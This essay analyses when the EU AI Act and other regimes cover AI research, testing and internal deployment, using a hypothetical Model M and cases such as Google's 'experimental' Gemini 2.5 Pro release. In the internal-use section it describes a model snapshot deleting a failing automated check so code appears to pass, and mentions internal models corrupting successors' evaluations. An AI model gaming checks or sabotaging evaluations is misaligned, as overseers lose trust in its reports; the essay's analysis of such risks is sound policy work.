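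For a small grammar model, losing both exemptions would change very little, since the Act imposes hardly anything on a model by itself unless it is general-purpose. If the model is capable enough to be general-purpose, the group could have the duties of a model provider, with some relief for open-source releases. If the group adds a web page where visitors can chat with the model, it has published an AI system. The Act exempts many open-source systems, but not from its transparency rules, so the group may have to tell visitors that they are dealing with AI.

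Demonstrations like this are common in the field. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) examines the exceptions for scientific research, product-oriented research and open source, and concludes that in many cases the Act does not account for how AI researchers work. This example is one such case, because the researchers treat weights, code and a demonstration as parts of publishing one result, while each may have a different legal status under the Act.

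If a company later downloads the model and builds a hiring tool on it, the company becomes the provider of that tool. The amended Act also exempts people who publish open-source components, other than general-purpose models, from signing agreements to help the makers of high-risk systems comply. So researchers who release a modest model are not responsible for every product that somebody else builds on it.

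### Product work labelled as research

A company that plans to sell a system for reading medical scans might call the whole project scientific research. The label makes no difference during laboratory work, because Article 2(8) already covers product development. It becomes useful when the company wants to try the system on patients.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, but the one in Article 2(6) has no such limit. A system intended solely for scientific research can therefore be used in a hospital, with real patients, and remain outside the AI Act, though medical and data protection law would still apply. A company that hoped to sell the same system would need to follow the Article 60 procedure to test it there, once the high-risk rules apply. Two identical tests with the same risk to patients can thus fall under different rules because of what the developers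 intend to do next, which gives companies a reason to describe their intentions carefully or dishonestly.

The scan company should not qualify for the research exemption in Article 2(6), because it developed the system to sell it, so science was not its sole purpose. A sales plan or a pitch to investors would prove this. But an inspector may struggle to apply the test in practice, because the Act does not define scientific research, universities often work with companies, and public funders may require scientists to find commercial partners. A system's purpose can also change. A hospital might build a system purely for a study and discover two years later that it could sell it. Article 2(6) is most naturally read as ending the exemption when the hospital adopts the new purpose, but it does not settle whether the earlier years stay exempt, or what happens to a product that its makers later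 set aside for research only.

A company could also avoid the rules without changing the label. It could run its servers outside the EU, but this alone may not work, because the Act also covers foreign providers and deployers when the system's output is used in the EU. Testing on people outside the EU, and using the results only there, would be more effective. A company could also feed live data into something it calls a simulation, which raises the same difficulty as the overnight copies in the hiring example. Or it could split a system into parts and describe each as an unfinished component. An authority that looked at what the parts do together would probably see through this, but it often won't know about the test until the system is released.

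The Commission knows that the exemptions are unclear. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a notice on a Commission website, reported in January that stakeholders had asked for more detail on how to apply them, particularly in pre-clinical research and the development of medical products. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission notice, adds that the Commission will make this a priority. Guidance could help with the hospital cases, but adding a limit on real-world testing to Article 2(6) would take an amendment.

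### The Council of Europe and China

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, drew the boundary differently in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024. The convention excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

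Under this rule, the location of a test and the plans for selling the system matter less than what the test could do to people. This suits silent tests fairly well. A test of the hiring tool may have little potential to interfere with anyone's rights, beyond the use of their data, if the rankings are certain to stay hidden, but it has more if they might leak to recruiters. Because potential is enough, the rule also covers a dangerous test that has not yet gone wrong. But the rule is vague, since almost any test on personal data has some potential to interfere with privacy. The convention binds countries, not companies, and gives countries considerable freedom in how they deal with the private sector, so M's developer would have duties only under whatever national law put the convention into effect.

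China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, whether or not the work is scientific or a real test. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years without coming under the measures. Once it offers a public service, though, some of its duties cover earlier development, such as the duty to use lawful sources of training data.

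The exclusion applies only to the 2023 measures. Separate trial rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, cover research itself. They require institutions to submit some projects to an ethics committee and then to outside experts. These projects include developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks. In this respect, China's rules as a whole are closer to the medical model than the 2023 measures are on their own.

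The table applies the three main rules to Model M, assuming that the developer offers it in each place.

| Event | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 1 February to 12 May | Exempt as development | Excluded | Outside |
| Staff use, from 1 June | Disputed, since own use can count as putting into service | Unclear whether M is "available for use" | Outside |
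| Tests with safeguards off, from 15 June | Exempt while in the laboratory | Covered if the tests could interfere with rights | Outside |
| Snapshot to an evaluator, 1 July | Probably exempt as testing | Same as for the June tests | Outside |
| Preview for 40 firms, 15 July | Probably covered | Covered | Unclear whether 40 firms are "the public" |
| General release, 1 September | Covered | Covered | Covered |

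M never qualifies for the EU's scientific research exemption, because its developer always meant to sell it. Even if the developer calls the July preview a test, it probably ends the development exemption after 164 days, because the firms are getting a working product for their own business. The developer also cannot get a preview of a general assistant approved as a trial under Article 60.

The three rules differ most over the tests in June. China's measures exclude them because the public has no access to M. The EU exempts them because M is in development and the tests are meant to stay inside the laboratory. Only the convention makes the exemption depend on what M could do to outsiders if the laboratory failed to contain it.

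## When an AI system counts as complete

The development exemption lasts until a company supplies its model or system, and under EU product law a company can place only a finished product on the market. Whether M's July preview ends the exemption therefore depends partly on whether M is finished by then. It is usually easy to tell when a physical product such as a toaster is finished, but the AI Act does not define a finished model, and the obvious definitions give dates for M that are months apart.

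| Possible test | Date for Model M | How the developer could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training has ended | 12 May, or later, since training resumes in the autumn | Keep a small training run going |
| The weights are frozen | Any day on which the developer saves a snapshot | Choose which snapshot to call the model |
| The safeguards are in place | By 1 September for the public version, never for the test version | Leave one safeguard for later |
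| The developer says it is finished | Whenever the developer likes | Call the release a preview |
| Outsiders can use it | 1 July, 15 July or 1 September | Limit access, or keep the model in-house |
| It can do its job | 1 June at the latest | Define the job narrowly, or avoid measuring |

### Six possible tests

The end of training is the most natural choice, and for M it gives 12 May. But the developer trains M again before 1 November, so either M was finished twice or customers spent September and October using an unfinished model. A developer who wanted to postpone its duties could keep a token training run going. Some systems also go on learning from their users after release, and these would never be complete at all. (The AI Act allows for such systems, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.)

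Treating a system as complete once its weights are frozen has the opposite problem. A saved copy of the network no longer changes, so every snapshot would count as complete, including those from the first minutes of training, which produce mostly gibberish. Frozen weights also give a regulator no information about the tools and permissions around them.

If a model were complete only with its safeguards in place, the version of M that testers run from 15 June would never be complete, because nobody intends to add safeguards to it. If a developer sold that version, it would still count as incomplete, even though it is the version that most needs regulating. Lawmakers would also have to decide which safeguards count. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 and fewer restrictions, but it would be odd to call it incomplete.

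A developer's own statement that its system is complete is easy to check and gives an exact date, but relying on it lets the developer choose when its own legal duties begin.

The test closest to the AI Act treats a system as complete once outsiders have access to it. Under this test, M has three possible completion dates, depending on who counts as an outsider, and a model that the developer keeps to itself has none.

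The last test, whether the model can do its job, resembles the FDA's rule for finished medical devices. That rule works for dialysis tubing because tubing has one job. M might write passable advertising copy in March and useful code by June, but never give reliable legal advice. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no assessed purpose to compare them with. A developer who never measures an ability also won't know when M acquired it.

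### The "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 shows how much can depend on whether a model is labelled experimental. On 25 March, Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, announced the model in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) as "an experimental version" and said that it led common benchmarks. Google did not publish a model card, its name for a system card. Within days it had offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people according to TIME.

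At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish such reports for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). It made similar pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These commitments were voluntary, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

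On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said there was no report because the release was experimental. According to TIME, she said Google releases such a model in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model, and publishes the model card when it launches the production version. She added that Google had already run its safety tests.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. By then the label had changed from "experimental" to "preview". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or now withheld the results until a model reached all users. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with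 details of specific evaluations. Google had found significant, though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas including hacking.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its pledges. They argued that calling a publicly accessible model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations", and asked the company for a more sensible definition of deployment. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, but only after the release.

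Google's explanation has some merit. User feedback does improve models, and a long report on a version that will change within weeks soon goes out of date. In May, Google's *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* announced a new version of the model with "significantly improved capabilities for coding", under the same name. Google later released another preview and said it would become the stable version within a couple of weeks.

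But the explanation depends on the release being limited, and a release to hundreds of millions of people is not limited. If the tests were already complete, as Doshi said, Google could have published a short summary on the first day and updated it later. Google also kept the experimental version available free when it began charging developers for higher usage limits, according to its *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, so the free version was not a brief trial that ended when the product went on sale.

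A developer may never remove a label like this. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the previous model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, as released only as an experimental model. If completeness depended on the developer's word, Gemini 2.0 Pro would never have been complete. Other labels can have the same effect. OpenAI said it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because the model was "not a frontier model".

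Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), what a developer calls a release does not affect whether the model has been placed on the market. The examples of placing a model on the market include offering it for the first time in the EU through a web chatbot or an API, an interface through which other software can use it. M's developer could not postpone its duties on 1 September by calling the release experimental.

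### Between testing and release

Some tests with outsiders look much like releases. CERRE describes three common ones. Developers put unreleased models on sites such as LMArena, where visitors compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. They run A/B tests, in which a random share of an existing product's users get answers from the new version. They also give selected organisations private previews.

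Google said in its launch post that Gemini 2.5 Pro had entered LMArena's ranking in first place, so members of the public had presumably been voting on its answers before the official release.

CERRE warns that treating every external test as a release would burden developers who update their models often, but that a very permissive reading of the exemption would make the Act less effective. The number of people involved isn't enough to decide which tests should count as releases. If M had 10 million users, an A/B test on 1% of them would reach 100,000 people, and most people would still call it a test. They might call the July preview a sale, although it reaches only 40 firms.

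What people do with a model's answers is a better guide to whether it has been released. Visitors to a comparison site often ask throwaway questions and know that they are judging a model. Preview customers may build the model into their business. Users in an A/B test are doing their ordinary work, and unless the developer has asked them to opt in, they may not know that anything has changed. By this measure, even an A/B test that lasts only a week is closer to a release than a comparison site is.

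Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 also falls somewhere between testing and full release. The company published a system card, as it does for a finished product, but did not offer the model to the general public. It took a similar approach with Mythos 5.

A limited release like this resembles a test because the developer chooses who gets access, can watch how they use the model, and can withdraw it. It also resembles a sale, since the recipients are outside the company and can use the model for their own purposes. The Commission's examples of market placement include no minimum number of customers, so commercial supply to a single EU firm could be enough. This seems right, because if legal duties began only at general release, they would apply to a developer's safer models but not to one it restricted as too dangerous for the public.

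### When testers examine a different version

Testers often get an earlier snapshot of a model, or a version with fewer safeguards than the released version. Anthropic evaluated several late snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which Pistillo quotes, mentions internal use of "a pre-final version". The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards turned off.

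A developer can also change a model after publishing the results. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April, before releasing a version with better coding in May. According to Google, the next preview gained 24 points on LMArena's scale. On the usual formula for such ratings, it would win about 53% of direct comparisons with the previous version, a slight improvement to voters. But the rating measures which answers people prefer, and a model could gain a dangerous skill without its rating changing.

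Google also said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Bankston objected that this might leave out versions with extra training for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

Tests on earlier versions are still useful, because M can probably do in September most of what it could do in mid-June. But a June result is only a prediction about the September version, and it becomes less reliable the more the developer changes M in between. A rule that accepted only tests of the complete version would remove this uncertainty, but it would move all the testing to the last days before release, when the developer has the least time to fix anything. A more useful rule would require developers to state which version each result describes and to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

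### Better results from the same weights

A model's abilities can still change after its weights are frozen, most simply when engineers give it tools. Without tools, a model can write a program but cannot run it, so the user gets a first draft with any mistakes still in it. If engineers connect the same model to a computer, it can run the program, read the error message and try again. A search tool lets the model find facts that were not in its training data.

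More running time also helps, because the model can reason for longer or make more attempts. Suppose M solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can check whether a solution is correct. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and so its attempts are rarely independent. But it can still be large for tasks where success is easy to recognise, such as finding a working attack on a piece of software.

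Better prompting works because a model's output depends on all the text it receives. Telling a model to make a plan, split the task into parts and check each one can lead the same model to a correct answer it would otherwise have missed. Software that manages an agent often combines all these methods. It supplies the tools, writes the prompts, stores notes and restarts the model when it gets stuck.

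Developers and regulators both recognise that what is added to a model can change what it is able to do. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by Pistillo, Anthropic wrote that it was plausible that models with "highly effective scaffolding" were not very far from being able to replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Kwon and Casper note that, under the EU's Code of Practice, giving a model extra tools or more computation at the time of use can require its developer to update the model's safety report.

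M's June results therefore hold only for the tools, prompts and time that the testers allowed. If the developer releases better agent software in October, M may be able to do things that it could not do in September, though nobody has trained it since May. The completeness tests based on training and frozen weights would miss this change.

### Changes after release

The AI Act treats changes to high-risk systems differently from changes to general-purpose models. A high-risk system already on the market or in service counts as a new system, and needs a new assessment, if it undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If another company makes the change, that company becomes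 the provider.

CERRE tries this out on an invented retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The retailer starts to use the tool to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos. That is probably a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer retrains the tool every year on the latest applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
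- The retailer uses the vendor's own settings page to lower the cut-off for the shortlist.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one.

Whether a later change requires a new assessment depends heavily on what the original one covered. A vendor who describes many future changes in the original assessment can make them later without repeating it. This is sensible for changes the vendor has examined, but it also gives vendors a reason to write vague, broad descriptions.

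The same paper gives a more troubling example from a hospital. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and two others use its score to suggest doses of anaesthetic and to set alarms on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it in a way the provider had planned and declared, so there is no substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the ward alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them. Examining one system at a time can miss a change like this.

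General-purpose models have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. The European Commission's guidelines instead treat a model's whole history as one lifecycle, beginning with the large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same model. M is therefore one model from 1 February onwards, including the November version. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, also interprets the guidelines to mean that later training by the provider never creates a new model.

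This stops a developer from escaping its duties by renaming a snapshot. A provider has to keep M's documentation up to date and, because M is a model with systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing its risks throughout the lifecycle. The developer has to account for the November update under these duties, but does not have to start the compliance process again.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this extra time to the model's whole lifecycle. As a side effect of this approach, a developer that released an "experimental" version to the public in July 2025 and the official one in September would have wanted the July release to count as placing the model on the market. It would also have had a reason to keep updating the old model instead of training a new one.

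### Ten small changes to M

The Commission has a different rule for those who modify someone else's model. They become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, a change counts as significant if making it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Training M took 2×10^26 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or about 6.7×10^25. This is more than six times the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the threshold is meant to be high, so that most companies that adapt a model do not take on a provider's duties. A company that crosses it has to document only its own changes, but for a model like M it must also assess and reduce systemic risk.

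The figure is approximate because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute within a margin of 30%. If M's developer reports 2×10^26, the true amount could be between 1.4×10^26 and 2.6×10^26, and the threshold could be between about 4.7×10^25 and 8.7×10^25.

A company that does not know M's training compute and cannot estimate it has to use a different threshold, one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24, which is 20 times lower. A company that trains M for another 10^25 operations is therefore well below the threshold if it knows M's training compute, and at about three times the threshold if it does not know and cannot estimate it. M's developer could turn such customers into providers by keeping M's training compute secret.

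Now suppose a company makes ten changes to M, each using 10^25 operations. Each change is well below the threshold of 6.7×10^25, but the running total passes it with the seventh. All ten together use 10^26 operations, half as much as M's original training. The guidelines contain no rule on whether to add up the operations from separate changes.

The company could argue that the guidelines compare "the modification" with the original model, and that it made ten modifications, each for a different reason. If it measured each change against the model as it stood just before that change, the percentages would even fall, from 5% for the first to about 3.4% for the tenth.

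The case for adding up the compute is stronger, at least when one company makes all ten changes. The compute figure is only a guide to whether the model has changed significantly, and splitting the training into stages doesn't make the change any smaller. The Act's threshold for systemic risk also uses cumulative compute. If each change were counted separately, any company could avoid the rule by stopping its training run every few days and calling the next part a new project.

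Adding up works less well if ten companies each make one change and pass the model on. The final version has been trained with 3×10^26 operations, a third of them by companies that are probably not providers. M's developer could not have foreseen the result, and the tenth company did only a small part of the work. If M's own developer makes the same ten changes, no threshold applies, because the model is still M and the developer is already its provider.

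Compute is also a poor measure of some important changes. A short training run designed to stop M from refusing dangerous requests might use far less than 1% of the original compute. It could still significantly alter the systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test, so the company that did it might be a provider despite using so little compute. Better agent software needs no training, so it would add nothing to the compute figure.

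### Can the law draw a line anyway?

This suggests that an AI model has no natural point of completion. Developers stop and resume training and add or remove safeguards and tools, and the system's abilities depend on how people use it. The European Commission acknowledges that the way developers build models "makes it difficult to clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle". Kwon and Casper add that many changes that look minor individually can together shift a system's abilities, and that one assessed system can split into several variants that then develop separately. The developer usually decides which changes are important enough to report.

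The law often draws lines through continuous processes. People mature gradually, for example, but setting the age of majority at eighteen works well enough. A legal line doesn't have to match a natural boundary, as long as it is clear, hard to manipulate and reasonably close to what matters for the law's purpose.

This reply is fairly convincing for changes after release, where there are two versions to compare. European guidance on medical device software already includes a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant changes. Under draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, the question is whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible or known risks more likely. CERRE proposes similar criteria and lists of examples for AI. These would leave some difficult cases, but far fewer than there are now.

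The reply is weaker for the first moment of completion, because M's developer can move almost every date in the opening table, while nobody can postpone an eighteenth birthday. The dates are also too far apart for a single date to suit every duty. Instructions for customers are pointless in June, when M has no customers. A duty to keep M contained during tests is of little use if it begins on 1 September, after the riskiest tests are over. The Commission's lifecycle approach avoids the problem of completeness by treating M as a single model from the first day of training. But this settles only what the duties cover once they apply, not whether they already apply in June, when the developer's own staff start to work with M.

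## Internal use before release

Whether M's developer has duties in June depends partly on whether its staff are testing the model to measure it or using it internally for work the company needs done. The difference shows in what happens to the output. An engineer is testing M if they give it a software fault that a colleague fixed last year, compare the two repairs, record a score and delete M's code. The engineer is using M internally if they give it a fault that customers reported this morning and add its repair to the product.

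Researchers disagree about what else the term should cover. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", so M's internal deployment ends when customers get it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object that this definition leaves out released models that staff still use for sensitive work. They define internally deployed models by "privileged tasks", such as generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the developer's infrastructure. Under their definition, M would remain internally deployed after September if staff kept using it for research. An unreleased M that only answered questions about holiday allowance would not count.

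The definition based on tasks fits the risks better, because a model that edits training code can damage the next model, whether or not the first is also available to the public. But the period of exclusive access matters more for when legal duties begin, since general release triggers most of them anyway.

### When work is also testing

The two can merge in coding work. Suppose an engineer asks a June snapshot of M to repair a program that fails one of its automatic checks. The snapshot deletes the check, so the program appears to pass. The engineer notices and asks again. This time the repair works, and it goes into the product. The company logs both attempts. The post-training team turns the failure into a practice task that rewards a real repair, and two weeks later staff receive a new snapshot trained on it.

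The company got working code from that session, but it also learned something about M and gained material to train it with. Kwon and Casper argue that a single use can be both operational work and part of development, and that a model can pass from experiment to reliance without a clear moment of deployment. If five engineers try M on 1 June and 500 depend on it by August, no day in between clearly marks when M was deployed.

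AI companies already use their own systems to help develop AI. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Google DeepMind says, in an account cited by Pistillo, that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini models, made the training of those models more efficient.

One way to classify mixed cases is to ask whether the company keeps the output and relies on it. By that measure, the June coding is internal use, even though the logs also help to train M. If any use that yields training data counted as development, a company could exempt all its internal use just by saving the logs.

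### How long models stay inside

OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. This is the usual example of long internal use, and it also shows how hard it is to separate use from testing. Pistillo counts those months as internal deployment, but OpenAI described them as time for safety research, risk assessment and iteration, as Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

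Later periods have probably been shorter, though developers often don't disclose them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) mentions three weeks of outside safety testing before GPT-5's release. That is how long the evaluator METR had access, and OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, with access limited to selected partners.

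Anthropic's staff also used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 before release, according to the company's system cards, but the passages Pistillo quotes don't include when this use began or how many staff were involved.

In a May 2026 report, which Pistillo quotes, METR estimated that in February and March the best models inside companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public models. This estimate does not measure how long or how heavily staff use any particular model before release, but it suggests that M's 92 days of staff use before general release are plausible.

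Companies' internal models could move further ahead of their released ones. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed AI researchers about models able to do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on release, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public release. The group is small and these are forecasts, but the commercial reasoning is plausible, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if competitors don't have it. One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs (distillation). If legal duties began only at release, they would never apply to the large model, which is the most capable one.

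### What an internal model can damage

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a developer can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Staff could misuse the model, or an agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it. Testing after internal use has begun cannot prevent harm already done. METR therefore recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum.

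M's developer may be starting internal use and testing in the wrong order. Its staff start coding with M on 1 June, two weeks before the tests with safeguards off begin on 15 June. The developer could still meet METR's standard if only a few engineers have access to M during those two weeks, but not if the whole company does.

Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to the training infrastructure, the weights and the software that runs safety evaluations. A misbehaving model with this access, which a customer's chatbot lacks, could corrupt the data or evaluations that the company uses for its successor, and the damage could build up over several generations of models before anyone noticed.

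Internal use is safer in other respects. The company knows who its users are, employs them and can watch what they do, whereas a public model has millions of anonymous users. This is a good reason to apply different duties to internal use, perhaps on monitoring and permissions instead of instructions for customers, but a much weaker reason to exempt it altogether.

### Own use under the AI Act

The AI Act does not state whether it covers internal use, but Pistillo argues in detail that it does, starting from the Act's definitions.

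The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever they are based. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act does not define "supply", but related EU laws use the word for making a product available. The Act's definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between employees and customers. A developer that gives its staff in the EU a working coding assistant has therefore arguably put that assistant into service. Because the Act expressly mentions own use, the developer cannot rely on the general exclusion in EU product law for goods that a company makes for itself.

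The argument so far covers only the system, which matters little by itself because an ordinary coding assistant is not high-risk. The important duties for M, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk, fall on providers of general-purpose models and begin when the model is placed on the market. Pistillo connects the system to the model through Recital 97, under which a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal use almost always involves such a system, because model weights alone cannot open a file or run a program.

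The development exemption then covers M's training and its laboratory tests up to 31 May, and the Act applies to the staff's use of M from 1 June.

If this is right, internal use also affects the tests that follow it. The exemption covers testing before a model is placed on the market, and by 15 June M would already count as placed on the market. The developer could hardly claim that the version without safeguards is a different model, because the Commission treats M as one model throughout its lifecycle. The software around the test version might still be an unfinished system, but duties would apply to the model inside it. A developer that wanted to keep its riskiest tests within the exemption would have to run them before its staff started to rely on the model, which is also the order METR recommends.

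A developer could argue that an internal tool has no "intended purpose", because the Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and an internal tool may have none of these. M's developer could add that M's purpose is to serve customers and that the staff are only trying it out. Pistillo answers that a provider who intends to use a system internally has given it that purpose. The claim that staff are only trying M out is believable for an afternoon's experiment, but not after M's code has been going into products for weeks.

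### Nobody puts a model into service

A stronger objection comes from the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which sets out who the Act applies to. It covers providers that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Since the legislators used both terms for systems and only one for models, they may have meant to leave out models used only internally. The exclusion of research and prototyping models in Article 3(63) also supports this reading.

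The reply depends on how much legal effect a recital has. Pistillo cites a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital may help interpret a rule. But a recital cannot override an article, and Pistillo relies on that principle elsewhere to reject a broad reading of another recital, on scientific research. The question is whether Recital 97 clarifies "placing on the market" or extends it beyond the definition in Article 3(9), which is first making a model available on the Union market. A coding assistant that only employees can see is not on any market in the ordinary sense.

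On the other hand, the Act leaves several parts of the definition open, including "supply" and "in the course of a commercial activity", and the recital can help clarify them. The recital also refers separately to systems that a provider makes available on the market and systems that it puts into service. The reference to putting systems into service would add very little if a model inside a purely internal system always fell outside the Act.

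Pistillo also considers an argument that does not rely on Recital 97. A 2023 EU regulation on deforestation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. If the term had the same meaning in the AI Act, giving M to staff in the EU would itself place M on the market. But that reading would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, and Pistillo finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive.

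Consistency is another argument for covering internal general-purpose models. If the Act excluded them and the systems built on them, it would cover internal systems that use weaker, specialised models but not those that use the strongest. That would be a strange result for a law about risk, although Pistillo accepts that it might fit the Act's generally lighter treatment of general-purpose models.

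### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 also contains the developer's best defence. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines apply the same conditions in reverse. According to the Commission's summary, internal use places a model on the market if it is essential to something the company supplies to others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. Pistillo cites this example to support a broad reading of "placing on the market" but quotes only the words about internal processes. The full example is narrower. It confirms that a model can be on the market without any customer having access to it, but not that all internal use places a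 model on the market.

Some uses are easy to classify under these conditions. If M screens every message to the developer's public chatbot and the chatbot cannot run without it, M is essential to a service. If M decides which European users to ban, it probably affects their rights. If M tidies the minutes of staff meetings, the use is probably purely internal.

Writing code for the chatbot is a harder case, because neither the recital nor the Commission's example explains "essential". If it means that the service would stop without the model, M would not be essential on 1 June, since the engineers managed without it on 31 May, but it might become essential as they came to depend on it. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Even at that level, a company could argue that no single model is essential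 because an older one could take over. If "essential" instead means that the model made a necessary part of the product, M could qualify with its first important repair.

The defence is strongest when staff use M only to design its successor, because no current customer depends on that work and it may not directly affect anyone's rights. This is also the use that worries researchers most, because a hidden fault could pass into later models.

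But the next sentence of the recital seems to rule out this defence for models as capable as M. General-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential for serious harm. M's training compute was 20 times the EU threshold, so the Act presumes that it is one of them.

A developer could reply that the exclusion for internal processes is just as absolute, since it applies "in any case". It could also read "relevant obligations" as only those duties that already apply to models on the market, but that would make the sentence a tautology. The sentence reads more naturally as a limit on the exclusion just before it, which would then protect only the internal use of less capable models. Still, the Commission's example doesn't distinguish between more and less capable models, and a company facing a fine would cite it.

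### A model built only for research

A company might instead train a model only to speed up its own AI research and never sell it. The interviews suggest that such models may become common. Could such a model qualify for the scientific research exemption, even though M does not?

Pistillo looks for an answer in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which also separates scientific research from research aimed at products. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Work to scale up or improve a production process is product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would be scientific research, but a model that improves the company's training methods or helps it use its chips more efficiently would not be.

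The limit on scale does not transfer well, as Pistillo recognises. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and EU data protection law has a broad notion of scientific research that includes privately funded work. Purpose is a better guide, though it becomes unclear when a general discovery about learning later becomes the basis of a product. In the typical case it is clear, because a company that uses a model to build its next commercial model is doing product research, even if it never sells the model it uses.

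### Model M in Dublin and San Francisco

Suppose that on 1 June M's developer, based in San Francisco, gives its coding assistant to engineers there and in its Dublin office. The Dublin engineers' work seems to count as own use in the EU, wherever the servers are. By Pistillo's argument, the developer has then put the assistant into service, M counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models with systemic risk begin that day. That is 44 days before the preview for 40 firms and 92 days before general release. The developer is also a deployer in the EU, but that adds few duties for an ordinary coding tool.

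Now suppose that only the San Francisco staff have access. Their work is not own use "in the Union" on any ordinary reading, and nobody in the EU is using the system. The law could still apply through its rule for foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs a research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff. Code that M writes could be output in the same sense if engineers in San Francisco sent it to colleagues in Dublin.

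However, this route brings the *system* under the Act, while Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market only if the provider has put the system into service or made it available on the market. Shared code might therefore leave the developer with the light duties for a coding assistant and none of the duties for M. If any software that reached Europe triggered the full duties, the Act would cover much of the world's internal coding, which the legislators probably did not intend.

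| Question about 1 June | Staff in Dublin and San Francisco | Staff in San Francisco only |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer put a system into service in the EU? | Arguably yes | Probably not |
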